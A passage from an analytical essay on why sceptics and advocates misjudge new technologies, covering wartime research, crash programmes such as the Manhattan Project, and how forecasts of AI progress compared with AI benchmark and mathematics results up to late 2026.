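Several doubters analysed one design correctly and then concluded that no design could achieve the goal, as Dionysius Lardner did with his 800-ton steamer. The astronomer William Pickering made the same mistake a few years after the first flights, when he argued that aeroplanes had no hope of racing against trains or cars. He said that the power an aeroplane needs rises with the cube of its speed, so if 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, 100 miles an hour would take 470. This rule holds only if the aeroplane's shape stays the same. In September 1913 a streamlined French monoplane flew at about 127 miles an hour with 160 horsepower; Pickering's rule would have required 960.

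Doubts about a known method are sound when every alternative has the same problem. A nuclear-powered bomber, for example, would have needed heavy shielding whatever reactor it carried.

Other doubters assumed that nobody would pay. In late 1945, anyone who knew that an atomic bomb weighed about five tons could calculate that carrying one across an ocean would take a rocket of about 200 tons, some fifteen times as heavy as the V-2. Clarke writes that the Pentagon virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years, while the Soviet government built one. He calls the Pentagon's decision the greatest failure of nerve in history, but he also says that the Soviet military no longer needed such a large rocket by the time it was ready, because bombs had become much lighter. The decision was therefore reasonable as military planning, although it helped the Soviet Union reach space first.

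Some doubts about a project remain valid even with a larger budget. The critics of the Human Brain Project, for example, were right even though it received hundreds of millions of euros.

### Multiplying pessimistic estimates

Suppose a project's cost is the product of five uncertain quantities. To be safe, an engineer assumes that each is twice the best guess, though each has perhaps a one-in-six chance of being that high. This makes the estimated cost 2⁵, or 32, times the best guess. But if the five errors are independent, some will probably be favourable and offset the others. If they also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a cost that high is only about one in eighty. A total with the same one-in-six chance as each input would be less than five times the best guess.

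J. W. Campbell's million-ton Moon rocket came from combining wasteful assumptions in this way. The same thing can happen with probabilities. If a project has five steps and each has an even chance of success, the whole project has about a 3 per cent chance. But a sponsor with enough money can try several methods for each step. With two independent methods per step, the chance rises to 24 per cent, and with three to 51 per cent. A doubter who multiplies the chances for a single route will be far too pessimistic about a project that uses parallel routes, as the Manhattan Project did.

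Multiplying the probabilities of success for each step is sometimes right, as with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which needed several advances at once and had no substitute for any of them. Optimistic errors also multiply, as they did in the MAUD Committee's estimate of the running cost per bomb.

### Laboratory experts and missing results

Someone who knows a process only from the laboratory may be too pessimistic or too optimistic about how it will work as an industry. Electromagnetic separation of uranium looked hopeless in 1940, before Ernest Lawrence enlarged the machines and the army paid for hundreds of them. The MAUD Committee's physicists, on the other hand, were too optimistic about production. William Knudsen, who had run car factories, gave a nearly correct estimate of how long it would take to build 50,000 aeroplanes. But DuPont, which had more experience of production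 than any physicist, still thought that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was unlikely.

Experts may also not know about results that others have kept quiet. Newcomb's 1906 book was out of date when it appeared because the Wrights had already flown, but few people had heard about their flights. Clarke gives a similar explanation for Lord Cherwell's doubts about very long-range rockets. Cherwell told the House of Lords in May 1945 that such a rocket would have to be more than 90 per cent fuel, and so could carry almost nothing. Clarke thinks this was a fair objection until the atomic bomb made even a small load worth sending.

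But Cherwell had advised Churchill on the bomb since 1941 and could hardly have mentioned it in a public debate. Secrecy about the bomb no longer constrained Vannevar Bush when he dismissed the intercontinental missile in December 1945, four months after Hiroshima. He had helped to start the bomb project and knew its secrets as well as anyone, so missing information cannot explain his mistake.

### The cost of looking credulous

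A forecaster may also hold back for fear of ridicule. The Technium, a technology blog, describes a futurist's dilemma: "Any believable prediction will be wrong. Any correct prediction will be unbelievable." That is too strong, since Wernher von Braun's dates for a Moon landing were both believable and close to right. Still, forecasters may face more ridicule for mistaken enthusiasm than for mistaken scepticism.

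The astronomer Richard Woolley reviewed a book on rockets for *Nature* in 1936. He called spaceflight "essentially impracticable" and rejected the book's comparison with the aeroplane as misleading. Twenty years later, he called space travel "utter bilge". Newspapers mocked him for the remark, but he still became a leading member of the committee that advised the British government on space research. Robert Goddard, who had been right about rockets, worked largely in secret after newspapers ridiculed him.

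Concern for reputation cannot explain every misjudgment, however. Wilbur Wright gave his estimate of fifty years to his own brother, and Fermi gave his ten per cent in a private conversation, so neither had much reason to pretend.

### Yudkowsky's argument about AI

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used these two remarks to argue against people who thought that work on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe could wait until AGI was close. AGI means AI at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual tasks.

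The title refers to an experiment from 1968. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. A student who was alone reported it 75 per cent of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people stay put because they are afraid of looking panicky, and that a fire alarm makes it respectable to leave. His argument runs as follows:

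1. Major advances often seem decades away a few years before they arrive, even to the people who make them.
2. An expert who does not see how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so the feeling of distance is weak evidence.
3. The date depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts know less than that.
4. Experts judge difficulty by their present tools, and the tools improve.
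5. Experts who call AGI distant have mostly not worked out what AI will be able to do along the way.
6. So no sign will convince everyone before AGI itself arrives, and people who wait for one will start too late.

The evidence that insiders are often surprised is thin. Yudkowsky relies mainly on Wilbur Wright and Fermi, and Fermi doubted that a chain reaction was possible, which is different from thinking it was decades away. Insiders who already had a method often forecast well. In 1942 Bush gave President Roosevelt a date for the bomb that was wrong by only weeks. The claim that insiders are often surprised is more convincing for the period before anyone has found a working method.

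On tools, Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. He also compares today's AI researchers with Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine". Yudkowsky thinks Rutherford said this partly because splitting atoms was so laborious. This misreads Rutherford, who objected that splitting atoms with beams used more energy than it released, a problem that easier experiments would not have changed.

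As evidence that experts lack a model, he describes a conference where several well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. He also cites a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 44 years, but did not expect them to be able to take over every occupation for 121 years.

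### The replies

The simplest objection is that technologies that really are decades away feel distant too. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed technologies will arrive within five years, and that experts feel that 45 of those 50 and all of the other 950 are far off. Then 45 of the 995 technologies that feel distant are near, which is 4.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all 1,000. If these numbers are realistic, Yudkowsky is right that the feeling is weak evidence, and he accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. But the feeling is still slight evidence that a technology is far off, so it gives no reason to think the technology is near.

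One reader compared the problem to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The average wait is twenty rolls, and it is still twenty just before the roll that succeeds. If a discovery has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, someone who expects it in twenty years is not mistaken, even if it happens the next morning. The same odds give about a 23 per cent chance of the discovery within five years, which may be enough reason to prepare. The comparison suits a sudden discovery better than the construction of a factory, because anyone on the site can see how much of the factory is finished.

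Other readers thought Yudkowsky was unfair to the panel. Nobody has an answer to such a question ready, finding the *least* impressive impossible task means comparing a great many tasks, and a wrong answer would be embarrassing. Forecasters can sometimes predict a long trend without predicting the next step, as climate scientists do without knowing next month's weather. The survey gap may also have an innocent explanation, since the researchers who gave the longer figure had first estimated dates for several occupations and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent.

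Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, disputes the idea that people need an alarm. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people in a group of actors stayed in the room even though a real alarm was ringing. Concern usually builds gradually. Someone asks whether anyone can smell smoke, someone else sniffs the air, and a third goes to look. Concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew in roughly this way, without a single event that convinced everyone. Grace tentatively accepts that people play down risks to avoid looking frightened. She advises them to correct for that and keep following the evidence, instead of assuming it will stay equally unclear until AGI arrives.

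Grace is also unsure that fear of looking frightened is the right explanation. People are just as reluctant to correct a professor's equation or wear a cape in public. In the original experiment, students who had not reported the smoke said they thought it was steam or air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. If people mainly dislike standing out, social pressure will favour whatever their colleagues already believe. That would make groups of sceptics too doubtful and groups of enthusiasts not doubtful enough.

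### Korzekwa's four patterns

Korzekwa looked at how major technologies arrived and suggested four patterns, one of which is that the first version is almost always poor. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message about as long as two tweets and failed after three weeks, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa considers the atomic bomb the clearest exception, because the Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon at once and had very little material for test devices.

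Improvement tends to be fast after a new technology appears. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser appeared in 1960. Computer chips are a counterexample, since they improved at a steady rate even when the underlying technology changed. Less famous advances usually come before a famous one, as very bright argon flashes did before the laser.

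The fourth pattern, which matters most for judging sceptics, is that experts disagree about which methods will work until one succeeds. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work, and some Manhattan Project scientists expected their device to fail completely. Korzekwa adds that these experts mostly agreed on what the problem was and knew what they did not know. The teams trying to fly the Atlantic were an exception to this pattern because they had little of importance to disagree about.

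Korzekwa acknowledges that this evidence is weak. Most of the technologies were candidates for AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps, so the sample favours those with a clear measure of progress. He did not test the patterns statistically, and he thinks there is roughly a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

Critics pointed out that the sample leaves out technologies that developed gradually, such as guns and mobile phones, and that anyone free to choose the measure and the dates can find almost any pattern. One critic argued that physics is a better guide than history, because physicists could have calculated the power of a nuclear bomb from the masses of uranium and the atoms it splits into, but not from the trend in explosives. Those masses do determine the energy available, but Fermi could not have used them to work out whether fission released enough neutrons for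 a chain reaction.

Experts also disagree about projects that fail. They were divided over the Human Brain Project, which did not produce its intended simulation. If experts disagree about successful and unsuccessful projects alike, an outsider can learn little from their disagreement about whether a new project will succeed. A poor first version is also little help in predicting success. It gives sceptics real flaws to point to, but many inventions that never improved started out as badly as those that did.

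### The opposite error

Advocates usually make the opposite error and underestimate time and cost, as Bent Flyvbjerg's data on overruns show. Part of the reason is that risks of delay compound. If a project needs ten independent tasks and each has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is only 11 per cent. Advocates also have a motive to underestimate, because a sponsor may reject an honest estimate.

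Clarke also predicted some technologies too early. Around 1970, he said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001. He also expected homes within ten years to have a console with a screen, camera and keyboard for exchanging pictures and text with anyone, but such consoles took about thirty years to become common. Clarke's law is only about what is possible, so a wrong date does not refute it, but an investor or a government also needs to know when a technology will arrive.

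Sceptics and advocates can both be wrong about the same project. A project succeeds if its sponsors spend as much as it needs, but sceptics often misjudge how much the sponsors will spend, and advocates misjudge how much the project needs. The MAUD Committee, for instance, badly underestimated the cost of the uranium plants. A sceptic in 1941 might have guessed that the United States would never spend more than $100 million on them, and concluded that there would be no bomb. He would have been right that $100 million was too little, but wrong about how much the United States would spend.

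This explanation works best when people already have a method and need to scale it up. It does not explain Newcomb's misjudgment, because inventors of flying machines did not lack money. It only partly explains Niels Bohr's, because he both overestimated how much industry a bomb would take and underestimated what a government would pay.

An advocate's low estimate can cause some of the spending that sceptics fail to foresee. Roosevelt approved the full bomb programme on an estimate that was far too low, and the plants were already under construction by the time the true cost was clear. But sponsors do not always continue funding a project, and President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft.

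## When can money and people make a technology arrive sooner?

Sceptics have often underestimated how much a sponsor would spend, but a large budget speeds up a project only if somebody knows what to spend it on. Levin and Maas (2020) give the most explicit account of when that is the case in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, where they ask how anyone could tell that AGI had come within reach of an effort like the Manhattan Project.

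### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how readily people can divide a problem into parts and work on them at the same time. A problem that depends on one missing idea has a small surface area, because hiring a thousand more researchers may not produce the idea sooner. As theory advances, researchers can break the problem into separate tasks that more people can work on. The "runway" begins when the remaining tasks are clear enough for a crash programme to finish them within a few years.

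Their example is the atomic bomb. They think that if the United States had devoted 4 per cent of its GDP, or even 40 per cent, to military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody knew then that a bomb would require isotope separation or explosive lenses, so no official could have hired people to work on them. By 1942 scientists had a list of such tasks, and spending that peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP was enough to build a bomb.

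The discovery of fission shows how suddenly surface area can grow. Before it, only Leo Szilard and Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Ord writes that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently had the idea within about a week of the news of fission spreading in January 1939.

This claim about what would have happened after 1932 is probably right, though nobody can test it. The money might still have made a difference. Fermi's team split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and Ord notes that Ida Noddack suggested in the same year that nuclei could split. She offered no proof and had little influence. A well-funded programme might have paid someone to check her idea, and physicists might then have known about fission four years earlier. But the United States needed more than six years to get from the discovery of fission to a bomb, so 1935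 would still have been far too soon for one.

Levin and Maas calculate that a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would have cost the United States about $80 billion a year in 2020. By comparison, the Human Genome Project cost the equivalent of $400 million a year, and they estimate that building the ITER fusion reactor costs just under $2 billion a year. They expect that a crash programme would cut a wait of more than a decade to between three and a half and eight years.

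### Ahead, already here, or absent

Levin and Maas describe three possibilities for AGI. In 2020 they thought the runway was most likely still ahead, because researchers did not yet understand some essential part of intelligence. The second possibility was that the field had already reached the runway. Existing methods would then produce AGI once developers supplied enough data and compute, and a government willing to pay could get there before the companies did. The third was that there was no runway. A single discovery that cost almost nothing to apply could turn existing computers and software into AGI, and a crash programme would not have been much use at any stage.

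They consider the last possibility unlikely, because large-scale engineering was needed in all of the most comparable precedents: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, a particle collider and a gravitational-wave detector. This is selection bias, because all five were very large projects to begin with. Neither the 1987 superconductor nor the first aeroplane came from such a project.

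A sponsor can also start too early. Levin and Maas think DARPA did so in 1983, when it wrongly judged that machine intelligence was on the runway. They argue that even if nine out of ten such attempts are premature, the tenth is reason enough to take the possibility seriously. This is a good reason to watch for a runway, but a sponsor also needs to know how to recognise one.

They suggest several signs of a runway. Researchers would have a list of smaller problems whose solutions would add up to AGI, and could measure how much performance improves with each extra unit of data or compute. Progress would depend more on equipment than on discoveries, tests would give quick results, and there would be more than one way round each obstacle. The behaviour of well-informed organisations is also a clue. If a laboratory's scientists admit that they could not usefully spend a much larger budget, they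 probably do not see a runway. Heavy spending is weaker evidence that one exists, since both DARPA and Japan's trade ministry spent heavily on machine intelligence in the 1980s without being close to achieving it.

### What money cannot speed up

Some tasks have to be done one after another, which limits how much adding people can speed up a project. Suppose a project would take ten years with ordinary funding, and nine years of that work could be divided among more people. Ten times as many people would finish it in just under two years. If only five years of the work could be divided, ten times as many people would take five and a half years, and a hundred times as many would still take slightly more than five.

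Slow tests also limit how much money and people can speed up a technology. Vaccine developers in 2020 could find out sooner whether a vaccine worked by recruiting more volunteers, but physicists at the ITER fusion reactor cannot find out how its fuel behaves until engineers have finished the machine.

Experts may also be scarcer than money. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) finds that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency through which Vannevar Bush directed American wartime research, had to ration people more than funds. Bush put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, for example, because the bomb was more likely to be ready during the war. OSRD could use money to attract experts from other work. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that it paid universities an extra 50 per cent for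 overheads, and companies an extra 100 per cent, so that they would lend their best people. But it could not train many new physicists before the war ended.

Adding people can even delay a project. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He called this an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, but new people do take time to become useful, and someone has to teach them.

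Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left, and their manager hires ten more. For the first month and a half, the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original programmers' time. The project finishes about four days later than it would have without them. If ten months of work had been left, the same newcomers would have brought the finish forward by almost four months. Brooks's law is therefore a warning about adding people late in a project, and doesn't show that large teams are always slow.

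Large teams also lose work to coordination. According to the Jargon File's *Brooks's Law*, the work that people can do grows in proportion to their number, but the effort of coordinating them grows with the square of that number. This is because every pair may need to talk. If each pair uses up 2 per cent of one person's work, 50 people get as much done as 25 or 26 who never had to talk, and 100 people, who form 4,950 pairs, get almost nothing done.

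But if the manager splits the hundred people into ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders deal with other teams, only 495 pairs have to talk and the group does the work of 90 people. This works only if the problem has a large surface area, meaning that it has parts that different teams can work on with little contact.

OSRD had to make this choice for each of its programmes. Its radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology grew to nearly 4,000 people. OSRD officials rejected a proposal to share the work among several universities because they thought a divided laboratory would be less efficient. Malaria research was much easier to divide because one chemist could make and test a compound without waiting for another. Gross and Sampat report that researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people.

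Radar transformed the war, but the best new malaria drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for it. American troops instead took atabrine, which was already on sale before the war, after researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective. Although the search for a malaria drug was easier to divide than the work on radar, it did not produce a new drug in time, and testing an old one helped more.

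### One customer or millions

The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city districts. Nelson (2011) wrote in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* that medicine had learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill people, but that there had been little progress in how we educate children.

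Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, argues that techniques improve fastest where inventors can draw on a strong applied science. They can then see which paths are promising and test an idea cheaply without building it at full size. Aircraft designers had wind tunnels for this and chemical engineers had pilot plants, but nobody has an equivalent for testing a new way of teaching children to read.

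Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz later proposed three rules for when research is likely to solve a social problem quickly, summarised in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. The technology itself must provide most of the solution, people must be able to agree whether it has succeeded, and the research should improve an existing method. Vaccines satisfy all three rules. They work reliably even in a badly organised health system, whereas the success of a method for teaching reading depends on much more than the method.

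Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010), in *Technology policy and global warming*, argued on similar grounds against calls for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme for climate technology. Each of those projects had to deliver one specific product, and its only customer was the government that ran it, which cared far more about meeting a deadline than about the price.

Low-carbon technologies, by contrast, have to suit customers all over the world, as different as power companies and dairy farmers. Most of these customers already own equipment that works, and have to compare it with new equipment whose reliability and running costs are uncertain. Mowery and colleagues add that fossil fuels look cheaper than they are because their price leaves out the damage from emissions. A successful prototype would leave most of these obstacles in place.

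Mowery and colleagues think the early computer industry is a better model. American military agencies paid high prices for the first semiconductors and computers, which gave manufacturers the experience to make them cheaper and more reliable. Civilian customers then started buying them. The agencies often insisted on a second supplier for important components, which spread the know-how to other companies. For energy, Mowery and colleagues recommend a price on carbon emissions, support for early buyers, and research programmes that last for decades.

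Solar power has developed much as they recommended, starting with subsidies for buyers in Germany and Japan. This supports their criticism of the Manhattan Project as a model. It also shows that public money can help a technology that millions of people must choose to buy, if governments use it to subsidise purchases as well as research.

### The reply from wartime research

Gross and Sampat largely agree with this criticism of the Manhattan Project, but they point out that the project was only one part of the American research effort. OSRD had dozens of programmes, more than 2,500 contracts and several customers, including the army, the navy and allied governments. It also had to get people to use the results, and it sent scientists to the front to help soldiers with new equipment such as radar. They consider OSRD a better model than the Manhattan Project for problems with many parts and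 many users.

In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War*, Gross and Sampat (2023) apply this to the COVID-19 pandemic. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, deliberately copied parts of the Manhattan Project and succeeded. But they point out that the government had no comparable programme for diagnostic tests, treatments or safety in schools. They think an agency like OSRD would have helped, which is plausible but hard to test.

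Their reply answers only part of the objection. OSRD's customers were armed forces, which could order soldiers to use a new device and did not have to profit from it. Gross and Sampat accept that climate technology is different, because private companies have to adopt it and countries would have to cooperate on a far larger scale than the wartime Allies did.

Gross and Sampat argue more convincingly that governments should accept waste in an emergency, because spending too much on research in a crisis usually costs less than spending too little. Suppose each month of a pandemic costs $100 billion, and backing one more vaccine costs $2 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of ending the pandemic a month sooner. The expected benefit is $10 billion, five times the cost. In normal times, if a month's delay cost only $1 billion, the same duplication would have an expected benefit of $100 million,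 a twentieth of its cost.

### Five conditions

These arguments suggest five conditions under which a crash programme is likely to make a technology arrive sooner:

1. Settled theory. People know a method that should work, and no step depends on a discovery that nobody has made.
2. A clear test of success. Everyone can agree on whether the product works.
3. Divisible tasks. Many people can work at once without constantly waiting for one another.
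4. Parallel routes. The project can pursue several methods for the hardest steps.
5. A committed payer. Someone will keep paying if costs rise, and will buy the result or pay for its use.

The table scores six projects on what people knew when the main effort began. The scores are judgements, and others might reasonably disagree with a few.

| Project and date scored | Settled theory | Clear test | Divisible tasks | Parallel routes | Committed payer | Result |
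|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, December 1942 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two kinds of bomb by August 1945 |
| Apollo, May 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Moon landing in July 1969 |
| Penicillin, summer 1941 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Large-scale production in 1944 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, May 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | First vaccines authorised in December 2020 |
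| Fifth Generation computers, 1982 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Research machines that industry did not adopt |
| Fusion power, 2006 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No power station by 2026 |

Apollo is rated "partly" for parallel routes because NASA compared several ways of reaching the Moon in paper studies but depended on one of them from July 1962. The Fifth Generation project had clear targets for computing speed but no agreed test of whether a machine understands ordinary language. Fusion researchers have tried both magnets and lasers, but no government has paid for a crash programme.

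Penicillin is the clearest failure of the list. Nobody in 1941 knew the structure of the molecule or how to make the mould produce enough of it, and drug companies at first had to build up production with their own money. Anyone using the five conditions would have expected a long wait. (The wait was still longer than Gross and Sampat suggest when they write that there was enough for Allied troops and civilians by 1943. They put a course of treatment at about a million units, so that year's output would have treated only some 21,000 patients.)

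Nelson offers a likely explanation. People can improve a technique without understanding it well, as long as they can produce variations and recognise the better ones. Penicillin researchers could make up for weak theory with a quick, clear test. They could measure how much penicillin each mould made, keep the best and try again. The parallel route, chemical synthesis, was less helpful. Gross and Sampat report that the prospect of synthetic penicillin may have discouraged companies from investing in fermentation plants.

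The atomic bomb's "yes" for theory was also partly wrong, because scientists discovered only in 1944 that a gun-type design would not work for plutonium. A project can look ready for a crash programme because nobody has yet discovered what is missing. The Manhattan Project succeeded anyway because it had another route to a bomb and enough money to develop implosion.

The list also fails for the nuclear-powered aircraft, because none of the five conditions covers whether the finished product will be worth having. The aircraft met most of the conditions but was no longer worth building once missiles could do its job.

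The five conditions describe when more money is likely to help, but they don't show when a technology will arrive. The synthetic rubber programme of 1942 met all five reasonably well and still made less than half of the Buna S planned for 1943. Some inventions also need very little money. The Wright brothers had no outside funding and few tasks to share, yet they flew within a few years for about $1,000.

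The table cannot confirm the list of conditions, because the conditions come partly from the same famous projects. A fair test would score new projects before anyone knew their results. Fusion comes closest, since its result is still unknown. Its three scores of "partly" suggest that a much larger budget would help, but less than it helped the Manhattan Project.

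## How have doubts about AI compared with what AI then did?

AI, like fusion power, is unfinished, but many of the forecasts made about it since the 1950s gave dates that have now passed. Enthusiasts made the worst early mistakes. Since about 2014, doubters have often underestimated how well AI would do in tests, while enthusiasts have promised driverless cars and other practical uses years too early.

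### Early promises and early doubters

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This came true almost thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985, when that deadline arrived, the driverless vehicle of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative was travelling at walking pace.

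The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such claims in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that people rely on skill and a sense of context that nobody can write down as rules, so programs made of rules would stall. He also mocked the chess programs of the day, and a chess program beat him in 1967. His argument about rules has held up better. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran into the problem he described, and the systems that later succeeded learned from examples instead. Like Niels Bohr, Dreyfus had a sound objection to one method, but the title of his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, extended it to computers in general.

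In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British research council that funded it. He found that programs worked on small, artificial problems but failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities grew too fast. A program with ten choices at each step has 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and a hundred billion billion after twenty. Lighthill was right about the programs he reviewed, and British funding for AI fell sharply after his report.

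### Ten years that took two

Computers took longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess because a Go player typically has about 250 possible moves, compared with about 35 in chess. In May 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, when a machine would beat a top professional on equal terms. He guessed ten years, and added that he didn't like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar figure that year by extending the trend in the programs' playing strength. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

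Coulom and Bostrom had described the existing method correctly. Go programs in 2014 evaluated a position largely by playing it out many times with semi-random moves. AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks trained on human games and self-play to pick out promising moves and estimate who was winning. With this new method, it improved on the trend set by the older programs.

Researchers' forecasts for other tasks then changed quickly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares surveys of machine learning researchers from 2016 and 2019. Between the surveys, the date by which they gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in leading mathematics journals moved 11.9 years earlier. For doing well in the Putnam Competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, it moved 29.3 years earlier. Each milestone had only about 37 forecasts, so some of this movement may be due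 to chance.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict AI's scores on standard tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected the best model to reach 12.7 per cent by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. A Google model reached 50.3 per cent. Forecasters were too low again in the next contest, for 2023, but Steinhardt's own forecasts were good. The new MATH result of 69.6 per cent was slightly below the middle of his range, and the result on a broad test of knowledge was somewhat above it.

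A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters" with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

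One such surprise does not prove that 2.3 per cent was wrong, since events with that probability should happen about one time in 43. But the superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI achieved on three other tests. Their average probability for the four outcomes was 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for the specialists. One good model can raise all four scores, so these results are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be.

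Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, overestimating how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median specialist expected 0.60 million tonnes and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Specialists were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions, neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

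People who expect rapid progress have predicted AI test results more accurately. At the start of 2025, 421 people, recruited mostly through an AI newsletter, predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

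| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
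| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Their forecasts were close on most of the tests and far too low on revenue. The table does little to settle the longer-term dispute, because those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about risks over the rest of the century.

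### The Riemann hypothesis, fourteen months later

In August and September 2025 the institute asked a new panel of experts a harder question, which was how likely AI was to solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems or help substantially in solving one. These are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a prize of a million dollars, and mathematicians had solved only one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the median answer as 60 per cent by 2040. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least 81 per cent, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30 per cent or less.

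On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved one of the six, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

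The proof is consistent with the median forecast, because 2026 comes before 2040, but it counts against anyone who expected a long wait. Assuming the same chance each year, a forecaster who gave a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2040 would have given only about 7 per cent for the fourteen months after the survey, and one who gave 81 per cent would have given about 12 per cent.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, started from the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most often. Thirty-two of them had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Because the list also counts the 68 problems that remain open, it is less prone to selection bias than a single famous proof or an anthology of famous mistakes.

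Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program such as Lean can check proofs automatically. A model can try many approaches and keep those that work, much as penicillin researchers tested one mould after another. Few other kinds of work can be checked so easily and with such certainty.

### Paid work and driverless cars

In 2025 many sceptics argued that test scores were a poor guide and that AI should be judged on work people pay for. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Elon Musk had written in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and on this evidence he was badly wrong.

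Thirteen months later, Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent on the index. A sceptic who said in 2025 that AI could do hardly any of these projects would have been right for about a year. Fable 5.2 still failed at nearly six in ten of them, and two other leading models in Anthropic's comparison scored about 21 per cent.

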